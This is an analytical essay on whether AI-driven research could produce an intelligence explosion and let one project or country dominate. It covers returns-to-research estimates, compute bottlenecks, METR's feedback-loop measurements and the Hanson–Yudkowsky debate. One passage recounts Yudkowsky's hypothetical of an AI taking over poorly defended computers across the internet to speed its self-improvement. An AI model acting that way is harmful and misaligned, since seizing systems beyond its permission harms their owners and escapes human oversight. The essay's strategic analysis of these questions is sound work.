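Progress accelerates when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. In the table, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months.

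| r | After one year | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23-fold | 1.9 years | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 16-fold | 2.5 years | 5 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 12-fold | 3.5 years | 10.4 years | Never |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and any number of doublings together take at most about fifteen times as long as the first. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the project is past the crossover in research labour.

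In these terms, Bostrom's worked example sets λ at 1, so doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and β at 0, so constant effort keeps producing doublings at the same pace. Once the system does nearly all the work, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth is then far more explosive than in the first row of the table.

Computer chips show that r can be high even when improvements get harder to find. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about twenty times while their research effort doubled a little over four times, which puts r at nearly 5. But a high r leads to acceleration only if the improved product also does the research. Chip progress did not speed up on its own because doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the research done on chips.

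### What is r for AI software?

When progress is steady, research effort is growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. In that case r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe Epoch AI's evidence on the condition for acceleration as imperfect and mixed across fields.

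Forethought built on this work in two reports. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate. In the sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden started from the computer-vision figure and adjusted it five times.

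| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines with new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only the starting figure is a direct measurement of r. The second row, for example, depends on a judgement that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of copies of an AI twice. Davidson and Houlden based this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If doubling training efficiency were worth only one doubling of copies, their final estimate would fall to 0.6 and progress would slow down. They give a range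 for r of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that it starts above 1. Such close to even odds seem about right given how many of the adjustments are guesses.

### How fast, and for how long?

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, which raises research labour 900-fold. They expect software progress to become only about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32, because the copies duplicate each other's work and have no more computers for experiments than the people had.

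In simulations that keep computing power constant, better software alone packs more than three years of AI progress into one year in about 60% of runs, and more than ten years in about 20%. Half of recent progress is attributed to computing power, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

When all four of the model's main parameters are set to their median values, little of this speed-up comes from the feedback loop. Progress starts at 8 times its old pace, peaks at about 9.3 times after eight doublings, and then slows as the software approaches its limits. Three years of progress takes about ten months, compared with nine if the pace had stayed at 8 times. Making ten years of progress in one year generally requires r to stay high and the limits to be far away.

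The jump may also be less sudden than the model assumes. Before full automation arrives, weaker AI systems will have sped up research and found many of the easy improvements. Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up so far may be part of the boost that the model attributes to full automation. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which the boost builds up gradually, and the results were broadly similar.

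Nobody knows where the limits of software are. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning over thirty years takes about 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28. Matching the brain would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. After adding guesses about how far an AI could surpass the brain, for instance by learning from better material, they estimate that there is room for between six and sixteen tenfold improvements. This uncertainty, which they call massive, matters because r falls towards zero as software approaches the limit.

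The time it takes to train each new model might also slow the loop, an issue the philosopher Toby Ord raises in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which, each time progress doubles in speed, the project uses one extra doubling of software efficiency to halve its training time. This barely changed the chance of making three years' progress in one year. Their model also limits how far software can improve, so Ord's objection to infinite growth doesn't apply to it.

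### When thinking has to wait

Kevin Kelly's objection, that faster thinking soon has to wait for slower processes, concerns what research effort is made of. So far we have assumed that AI can supply all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers an AI that can do only a share α of research tasks, while people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, the total research capacity cannot exceed

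L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is what the people could do without AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The formula applies when σ is below 1, which means that research needs some of every task.

If σ is 0, no task can make up for any other, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. An AI that does 90% of the tasks can then speed up research at most tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100-fold for an AI that does 90% of the tasks and 10,000-fold for one that does 99%. A project could therefore speed up greatly before it reached the ceiling. After that, better software would no longer add to its research effort, and progress would slow as improvements got harder to find.

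The ceiling rises without limit as α approaches 1. Kelly's objection is therefore much weaker for tasks that AI will eventually learn, such as choosing which problems to work on, than for processes that take time no matter who runs them. Experiments are the most important of these processes in AI research. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes computing power.

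### Can research labour replace computing power?

An AI laboratory that is short of computers can put more labour into choosing which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu show that the prospects for a software explosion depend heavily on how well this works. If labour and computing power substitute easily for each other, with σ above 1, then r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computers caps research effort, however many AI researchers the project runs. Explosive growth would then require software improvements to get easier as software advances, and in that case human researchers could set off the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

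When σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight in research. In the example above, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.5, so progress accelerated. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the exponent on labour falls to 0.3, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden also assume a σ of 1 and equal weights, but progress accelerates in their model because they set β at only 0.25.

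To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the laboratories responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

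Their other version of the model gave the opposite result. It uses the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the largest current models, instead of raw computing power. A laboratory with ten times as many computers can run no more of these experiments if its models also need ten times as much computing power to train. In this version, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra research labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

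We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This particularly weakens the second version, because it fixes the number of large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven other economists, calls their findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no evidence that it did.

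Davidson and Houlden have a good reply to the second version. The most important experiments are about as large as the leading models, so growth in computing power has not let laboratories run more of them. Software has still improved quickly, so freezing the number of computers would not remove something that past progress relied on. This is partly why they lower r only from 4 to 3 at that step. But past progress involved a few thousand people sharing those experiments. It is harder to believe that 900 times as much research labour could make good use of the same number of experiments.

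Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. If a trial a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result well, the same computers can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But an AI that kept getting better at learning from small trials could keep loosening the limit that computing power puts on research.

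A related worry is that new algorithms may help only on larger machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts evidence that past improvements in algorithms mostly helped large training runs. If this is true of algorithms in general, an AI confined to its existing computers could invent excellent methods that it couldn't use. But laboratories may have found so many large-scale methods because they kept buying larger machines. A project with a fixed number of computers would look for methods that suit them, as university researchers already do to some extent.

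### Is the loop strong enough now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, tries to measure the loop as it is today, with people still doing much of the research. It multiplies three quantities:

- the gain in algorithms from more research effort, which is r;
- the gain in research effort from more capable AI;
- the gain in AI capability from better algorithms.

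If the product is above 1, the acceleration can sustain itself.

The paper sets r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency has historically added about 4.5 points. For self-improvement to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double the research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

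Nobody has measured the gain per point. The paper estimates it from reports by Anthropic's staff that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The estimate is rough because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

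Redwood Research's more cautious guess of 1.55 times would mean a gain of less than 3% per point. Productivity would have to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported roughly that increase in October, but they had a more capable model by then, so the gain was spread over more points.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9% per point, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain a little over half as large, so extra human effort that would have made algorithms 1% more efficient by itself eventually makes them about 2.3% more efficient. The pace of progress could therefore double and still depend on continued growth in staff and computers, so the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace does not by itself show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

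But the result could easily change, because the paper lists estimates of yearly algorithmic progress for leading models that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold. If progress is tenfold and research inputs have only tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% per point. The loop would then already be strong enough on the paper's own estimate of 9%. If progress is 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%.

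An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last 4 points would be worth about 17%, enough to pass the 15% threshold. According to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July note for METR (2026), two of its authors called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

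Progress might not speed up, because AI systems doing the research may run out of ideas quickly. METR compared people and AI agents on a contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If this is typical, running more copies of today's AI would not help much. The result for agents came from a single run, though, and more capable agents might get further before they stall.

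Growth could also speed up briefly and then fade. An AI may be very good at improving some parts of training and poor at others, and the parts it improves least would then limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already gets half the possible performance from a chip can improve only twofold.

Spending revenue on more computers can also make the condition easier to meet. The paper shows that this spending adds to the strength of the loop, so the total could exceed 1 even if the software loop falls short. The authors have not yet estimated this total, and they expect these economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. To settle the software question, they want the laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and how many technical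 advances come from AI.

### Would acceleration give one project a larger share?

An accelerating project can pull further ahead of its rivals even if they are accelerating too. A project that stays three months ahead keeps the same proportional lead if everyone grows at a constant rate, but if everyone's growth is accelerating, those three months cover more and more doublings and the ratio widens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that even small differences in technical skill could open up large gaps in capability and power in this way.

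Suppose a leader has nine rivals, each three months behind but with as many computers as the leader, and all ten follow the growth equation above. The table shows the leader's share of their combined research capacity.

| r | At the start | After a thousandfold gain | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 14% | 12% |

With r at 1.2, the leader overtakes all the others combined, but only after its software has improved by a factor of several hundred thousand. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, acceleration ends after a gain of about 250-fold. The leader would overtake its rivals sooner if r were higher or its lead were longer, and later or not at all if they copied it.

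Even then, the leader would have most of the research capacity, which is closer to claim (b), out-innovating everyone else, than to claim (c), producing most of the world's output. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress is more likely in the near term to accelerate in narrow skills, such as improving algorithms, than in the broad abilities the wider economy depends on. It cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A project with the fastest-improving software could still need years to build the factories or win the customers required to turn that software into output.

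## Why would one project innovate faster than everyone else together?

An accelerating project outpaces its rivals only if it has an advantage that they don't copy. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would give anyone such an advantage in a series of posts on a shared blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later material, including a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for one AI pulling far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours.

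Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine intelligence to make growth much faster. Yudkowsky thought the growth would happen inside one project, while Hanson thought it would spread through an economy of many AIs and their owners trading with one another.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool. In his terms, one tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid one another in a loop, where A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When the loop is short and the aid is strong, the tools may improve one another very quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon die out, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

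UberTool believes it has found tools that can start such a storm. It plans to spend millions on them, sell a few minor patents, and keep the main improvements for its own developers. It will reveal its tools only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The company would need a burst of innovation that lasts far longer than most, gains useful in nearly every industry, and a way to keep outsiders from getting them. Hanson later listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is wider if competitors start with unequal resources, if past wins help a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower if information leaks, or if firms share standards, buy inputs from each other or own large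 stakes in each other. He thought the main reason farming and industry had spread fairly evenly was that information leaked more than it had in earlier transitions.

Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought UberTool would have to be doing something as important as the first animal or human brains to convince the venture capitalist, and he said farming was too low a standard.

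### What would the project have that the world lacks?

Hanson put the problem more sharply in his 2014 reply to Bostrom's book. He asked what would let one small project do so much better than everyone else, when people all over the world already try as hard as they can to innovate and to make their innovations widely useful. Feedback alone doesn't explain this, because better software helps people outside the project write more software nearly as much as it helps those inside.

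To match everyone else combined, a project with a share s of the world's research effort would have to be (1 − s)/s times as productive per unit of effort. With 1% of the effort, it would have to be 99 times as productive. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so it would have to produce about eight times as much innovation per unit of computing power as everyone else does. Even that would make it dominant only in AI research, not in world production as a whole.

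Hanson doubted that any project could be so much better at innovating, because he sees intelligence as an average of abilities at many mental tasks. Each task requires many specialised parts, so a system that innovates better in general needs better versions of thousands of them. He compared Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves coal and iron. This person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and brandishing it in the town square, but industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

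He also pointed out that a project that keeps its work secret stops others from building on it, but gives up revenue that would help the project grow. The project can still read everything its rivals publish, though.

Hanson did accept that one technology, brain emulation, might bring a sudden jump. An emulation is a scanned human brain running on a computer, and it is of little use until it works almost perfectly. The first team to get one working could therefore gain a lot at once.

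### A mind that can rewrite itself

Yudkowsky's main answer was that an AI could redesign its own mind, which people have never been able to do. People invented writing, science and computers with roughly the same brains as the first farmers. He calls the brain a protected level, because it makes the improvements but is hardly improved itself. If progress has accelerated even with constant brains, he expected much steeper progress from an AI that could redesign its own source code and then use the better code to redesign itself again.

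He contrasted this with drugs that each raise people's IQ by five points. These would barely change the protected level, and he could believe the world economy would double about every seven years with such drugs. He saw no reason to expect a similar doubling time with an AI that rewrites itself.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how much the speed of reinvestment matters. In December 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that improves by editing its code can use each gain immediately, while a company that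 needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested, and that history did not seem to fit it. If changes to the thinker matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but his data showed jumps of similar size for all three. He also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his account. Hanson added that an AI able to change its own design would not necessarily know how to improve it.

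His most important objection was that Yudkowsky had explained why growth would be fast but not why it would be unequal. This seems right, because if five laboratories all have AIs that can rewrite themselves, all five have the new kind of investment.

Yudkowsky suggested that one way a single AI might outpace everyone else is by acquiring more computing power. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to complete its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast, but that would still cut fifty years to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system.

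The leading laboratories no longer have that much room to expand. If OpenAI had acquired every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, its computing power would have grown about ninefold. Yudkowsky's two numbers imply that speed rises with the fourth root of computing power, so OpenAI would have become about 1.7 times as fast.

### A few large insights or thousands of small ones?

How unequal the outcome is depends partly on how many insights superhuman AI requires. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a comparison of the two men's forecasts, reports that Yudkowsky estimated about ten, and at one point suggested that one or two important ones might be enough. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team understood computer tools long before others did but did not become radically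 productive. Hanson accepted that a few insights are much larger than the rest, but thought powerful insights into AI architecture were quite rare.

A simple model shows why the number of insights matters. Suppose ten projects are competing, all insights are equally valuable, and each project has the same chance of finding each one. The table gives the average share of insights that the luckiest project finds.

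| Insights needed | Average share of the luckiest project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 12% |

With ten insights, the chance that any project finds more than half of them is about 1 in 700. So even if Yudkowsky's estimate of ten is right, luck alone would be unlikely to make one project dominant. His argument works only if finding one insight makes a project better at finding the next. This could happen if an AI used each insight to improve its own research, but the advantage would last only until other projects had the same insight.

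Yudkowsky also thought there might be a threshold at which a few last changes to a mind make an enormous difference, since humans and chimpanzees have similar brain anatomy, yet only humans developed science and industry. He called this only a light suggestion, because there was time for many changes after the two lineages separated.

Hanson distrusted arguments of this kind because it is too easy to invent a new theory for an event that nobody has seen. He wanted theories that had already proved useful on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked which theory, tested before humans existed, would have predicted them. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had the evidence to predict them well. Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's rule is fair, but it doesn't make his own theory any better tested.

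### Could a project keep its gains to itself?

Hanson argued in 2014 that a team with an improvement usually sells access to it. The sales pay for the team's next project, and the buyers build on the improvement. If powerful insights are already rare, those that one project keeps secret for years must be even rarer.

Yudkowsky thought an AI's gains would stay inside it even if nobody tried to keep them secret. In 2008 researchers were building AI systems with such different designs that one system could hardly use what another had learned. Even two AIs running the same program might, after each saw an apple for the first time, store the idea in forms that the other could not read. It would also be much easier for an AI to change its own code than to adapt the change for an AI with different code and sell it. The AI would therefore keep most of the further gains that its improvements made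 possible.

He also thought one large mind could do things that a market of smaller ones could not, just as one human can do things that four chimpanzees together cannot. A thousand scientists may between them have read every paper in a field, but they have to share what they know through slow conversation. A single mind that had read all the papers could connect their contents directly.

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky compared economies with species. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, largely because China could easily import knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so our ancestors kept getting further ahead of them. An AI project's lead might shrink like Australia's or grow like our ancestors', depending on how easily its rivals can copy it.

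The value of a lead also depends on how quickly everyone is growing. A project that is seven days ahead is only 5% better if AI systems double in capability every three months, but 128 times better if they double every day. Yudkowsky described an extreme case, which he admitted was implausible, where a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. No rival would find the same trick in those five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars.

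At the other extreme, an AI gains far more by selling an innovation than by using it alone, just as Stephen King sells his novels to hundreds of thousands of readers. Yudkowsky gave this example when he described a takeoff that spreads worldwide. He still expected a local takeoff, mainly because he thought an AI would get very high returns from improving itself. But chess programs had improved faster once their programmers shared the code, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would converge. Together, these points persuaded Yudkowsky that a widely shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

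### Why doesn't invested money explode?

Grace raised a similar puzzle in her reading group. People can invest money to get more money, yet we expect their returns to grow steadily. Why should investing intelligence to get more intelligence lead to explosive growth?

A reader, SilentCal, answered that an AI's work on its own architecture would be an entirely new field of investment. Modern economic growth looks steady to us but would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. Another reader, Larks, pointed out that people spend more as they get richer, which slows the growth of their savings. An AI project, by contrast, could in principle reinvest nearly everything.

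These replies give reasons for faster growth, but when one investor finds a profitable new field, others normally follow. When railways were new, many companies built them. The replies explain one project's dominance only if other projects can't invest in the same thing.

A third reader, Apteris, imagined an AI competing with a person to devise trading strategies. Lumifer replied that the person would surely have a less general AI to help. Apteris then cited a chess match in which a grandmaster using an older program lost 3.5 to 0.5 to Stockfish, the strongest program at the time. The match suggests that a person with last year's AI may lose to this year's AI. But anyone can download Stockfish for free, so the grandmaster was at a disadvantage because of the match rules, not because someone had kept the stronger program secret.

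### What if AI is already good at everything else?

Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this less likely now that machine learning has progressed so much faster. The same article describes Paul Christiano, whose argument doesn't depend on emulations, as the new leading advocate of gradual change.

Christiano treats AI research as one job among many. An AI about as capable as people should overtake them at AI research at roughly the same time as in other jobs, and probably later than in some. It would also speed up research in stages, taking over some tasks while people still contributed to others. By the time AI could do all the research, it would already be transforming much of the economy, and companies could share its improvements much as they share research now. A project with such an AI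 would therefore be competing with a world that was also speeding up.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that science often advances when many things come together at once. People use the same kind of brain for biology and astronomy, so an AI that could do one science might soon do them all. This weakens the case that such an AI would arrive gradually, but its sudden arrival at several laboratories would still not give one of them the lead.

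In 2022 Christiano predicted that the most impressive AI research systems would come from large laboratories that spent at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. That figure has turned out to be too low, if anything. He also predicted that, by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median estimate of about $1 trillion.

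Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026, and METR tentatively attributed most of the increase to AI. Judging by their third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI were then earning about $108 billion a year between them. The value to customers may be several times what they pay, so Christiano's lower figure is plausible, but his median looks high. AI seems to have begun speeding up its own development somewhat earlier, relative to its effect on the wider economy, than Christiano expected, which slightly favours Yudkowsky's view.

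A project could also jump ahead without producing anything more. In Grace's discussion of strategic advantage, Christiano gives the example of a company whose share of the world's resources rises from 0.01% to 90% because AI research capacity is suddenly revalued.

A jump in the value of one resource could make a company dominant only if the company owned nearly all of that resource. Suppose it owns all of a resource that makes up 0.01% of the world's wealth. The resource's value would have to rise about 90,000-fold relative to everything else for the company's share of the world's wealth to reach 90%. If the company owns only half of the resource, its share can never exceed 50%, however high the price goes. A jump in the value of AI chips could therefore give OpenAI at most about 11% of the world's wealth, even if it owned all the chips it uses, which it doesn't. A secret method or a far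 superior model would be more likely to make one company dominant, because one company could have all of it.

The jump would also have to be a surprise. Christiano thought a slow change wouldn't matter much, and clearer communication could make an abrupt one much less likely. If investors see the change coming, they buy into the company early or fund its competitors. They have been doing both, and OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation suggests much of the revaluation is happening in public.

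### Whose predictions have fared better?

Yudkowsky has said that later events supported him more than Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disagrees, and gives Hanson a slight advantage on the evidence available in 2023.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
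| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Very little | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The third result is the most doubtful. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that it seems nearly impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge. Another thought that developers mostly train new models without reusing old ones. Others replied that developers can combine models by averaging their internal settings, but this seems to require models that began training from the same starting point. Developers can, however, train one model on another's answers, as hobbyists did with GPT-4.

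Whether rivals can copy a project's methods matters more to its chances of dominance, and Hanson was clearly right on this point. Most leading systems came to use the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images alike. The wide variety of designs that Yudkowsky saw in 2008 has largely disappeared.

Yudkowsky was also badly wrong about computing power. He estimated that a mind as clever as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. OpenAI has committed about 50 billion dollars to computing in 2026 alone. Algorithms still matter a great deal, and by one breakdown account for about 45% of the growth in AI's effective computing power. Yudkowsky later replied that progress has needed so much hardware because researchers aren't clever enough to do without it. We may find out whether he is right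 if AI takes over the research.

Hanson's worst prediction, which the table omits, came in 2014, when he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Twelve years later, Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Hanson also pictured intelligence as thousands of separately built modules, which made it hard to foresee one network learning to write code, translate and answer medical questions from the same training. Yudkowsky had said that an AI able to do a job like biological research could learn many other jobs too, and today's general systems fit that description much better than they fit Cyc. The comparison found no clear prediction from Yudkowsky that such systems would have a simple design, although he later claimed to have made one.

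The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view that a good architecture can do without such knowledge. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for such narrow tools. Language models, which are far more general, learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the evidence so far favors Hanson on this question.

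A forecast Yudkowsky made in December 2008 may be the best guide to where the debate stands. He listed the paths that his theory allowed. In one, programmers with only partial insight push an AI fairly smoothly towards human level, and its intelligence can't explode just by adding hardware because it already uses so much. He thought this path unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened, but it describes the years up to 2026 well.

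Most of Hanson's levelling factors are also present. The leading laboratories use similar methods, sell their models to the public, and in some cases invest in or supply their rivals. But recursivity, the factor Yudkowsky added to the list, is growing quickly, and secrecy seems to be growing too, judging by Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment.

Hanson can therefore claim that an industry brought AI to this stage, not a small team with a brilliant idea. Yudkowsky can claim that the test is still to come, since he expected the explosion only when an AI understood AI research well enough to redesign itself. He said his theory would be wrong if programmers pushed an AI to the level of a very clever person and beyond, and it kept improving smoothly without ever taking off.

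## Could one company or country outgrow the rest of the world?

An AI project that out-innovated everyone else would still need factories, farms, mines and power stations to produce most of the world's goods. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson leaves war aside and asks whether a leader could come to dominate simply by growing faster. He writes mainly about countries, which already have large economies to grow from, and adds a shorter case for a single company. He calls the article speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

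### Why a lead would widen

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. The United States produces about eight times as much as Britain, and would still do so in a century if both kept growing at the same steady rate.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do both the mental and physical work that people do. An economy could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise with its size. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

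He models such an economy with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is the starting output, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(k·Y0). No real economy would get that far, but the larger economy starts closer to that point.

Suppose two economies neither trade with nor learn from each other, and one produces 60 while the other produces 40. Both have the same k, chosen so that the larger initially grows 3% a year and the smaller 2%. The larger economy's limit is then 33.3 years away.

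| Share of the time to the larger economy's limit | Years | Larger | Smaller | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy does well by present standards. Its output almost triples in 33 years and is growing at nearly 6% a year by the end, but its share of total output still falls to 2%.

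One economy could outgrow the rest of the world even if growth never approaches infinity. An economy with an output of 60 is 50% larger than one with an output of 40, which is a lead of about 14 years at steady growth of 3%. If both follow the same growth path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind. Once output on that path doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

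The model assumes that each economy's growth depends only on its own size. Countries don't grow like that today, because small ones can buy machines and ideas from large ones. Most of the objections Davidson considers are to this assumption.

### Trade helps the larger bloc

If countries trade freely, the size of their whole trading bloc determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew alone while all the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would start out three times as large. Once 90% of the time until that economy reached its limit had passed, the American share of world output would have fallen below 5%.

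A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else without trading. Once it has that much, it can use the threat of ending trade to help negotiate deals that preserve its lead. Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could bargain its way to half, because the others would do better without it. He points out that the United States hasn't managed this in the past 100 years.

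He does find it quite plausible that AI could raise the leading country's share of world output above half. If the United States grew eightfold relative to everyone else, roughly as Britain did between 1500 and 1900, its share would be about 73%. With the same relative growth, China would go from 20% to two thirds.

A group of allies might not need the boost to produce more than half of world output. By Forethought's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5%, though they would lose their majority without Canada. The majority also depends on measuring output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, the US share falls from about a quarter to about 14%, based on the IMF's totals for 2026.

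### Could a leader do without its suppliers?

The equation treats output as a single good, but growth requires roads, solar panels, robots, chipmaking machines and much else, and no country makes all of them. A leader that stopped trading would have to work out for itself how to make whatever it had been importing. Davidson imagines that every country loses two thirds of its output as a result, in which case a leader with 60% of the world economy would still have 60%.

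The assumption of equal losses may not hold, though. If the leader lost four fifths of its output and the others lost half, the leader's output would fall from 60 to 12 and the others' combined output from 40 to 20, so the leader would no longer have a majority.

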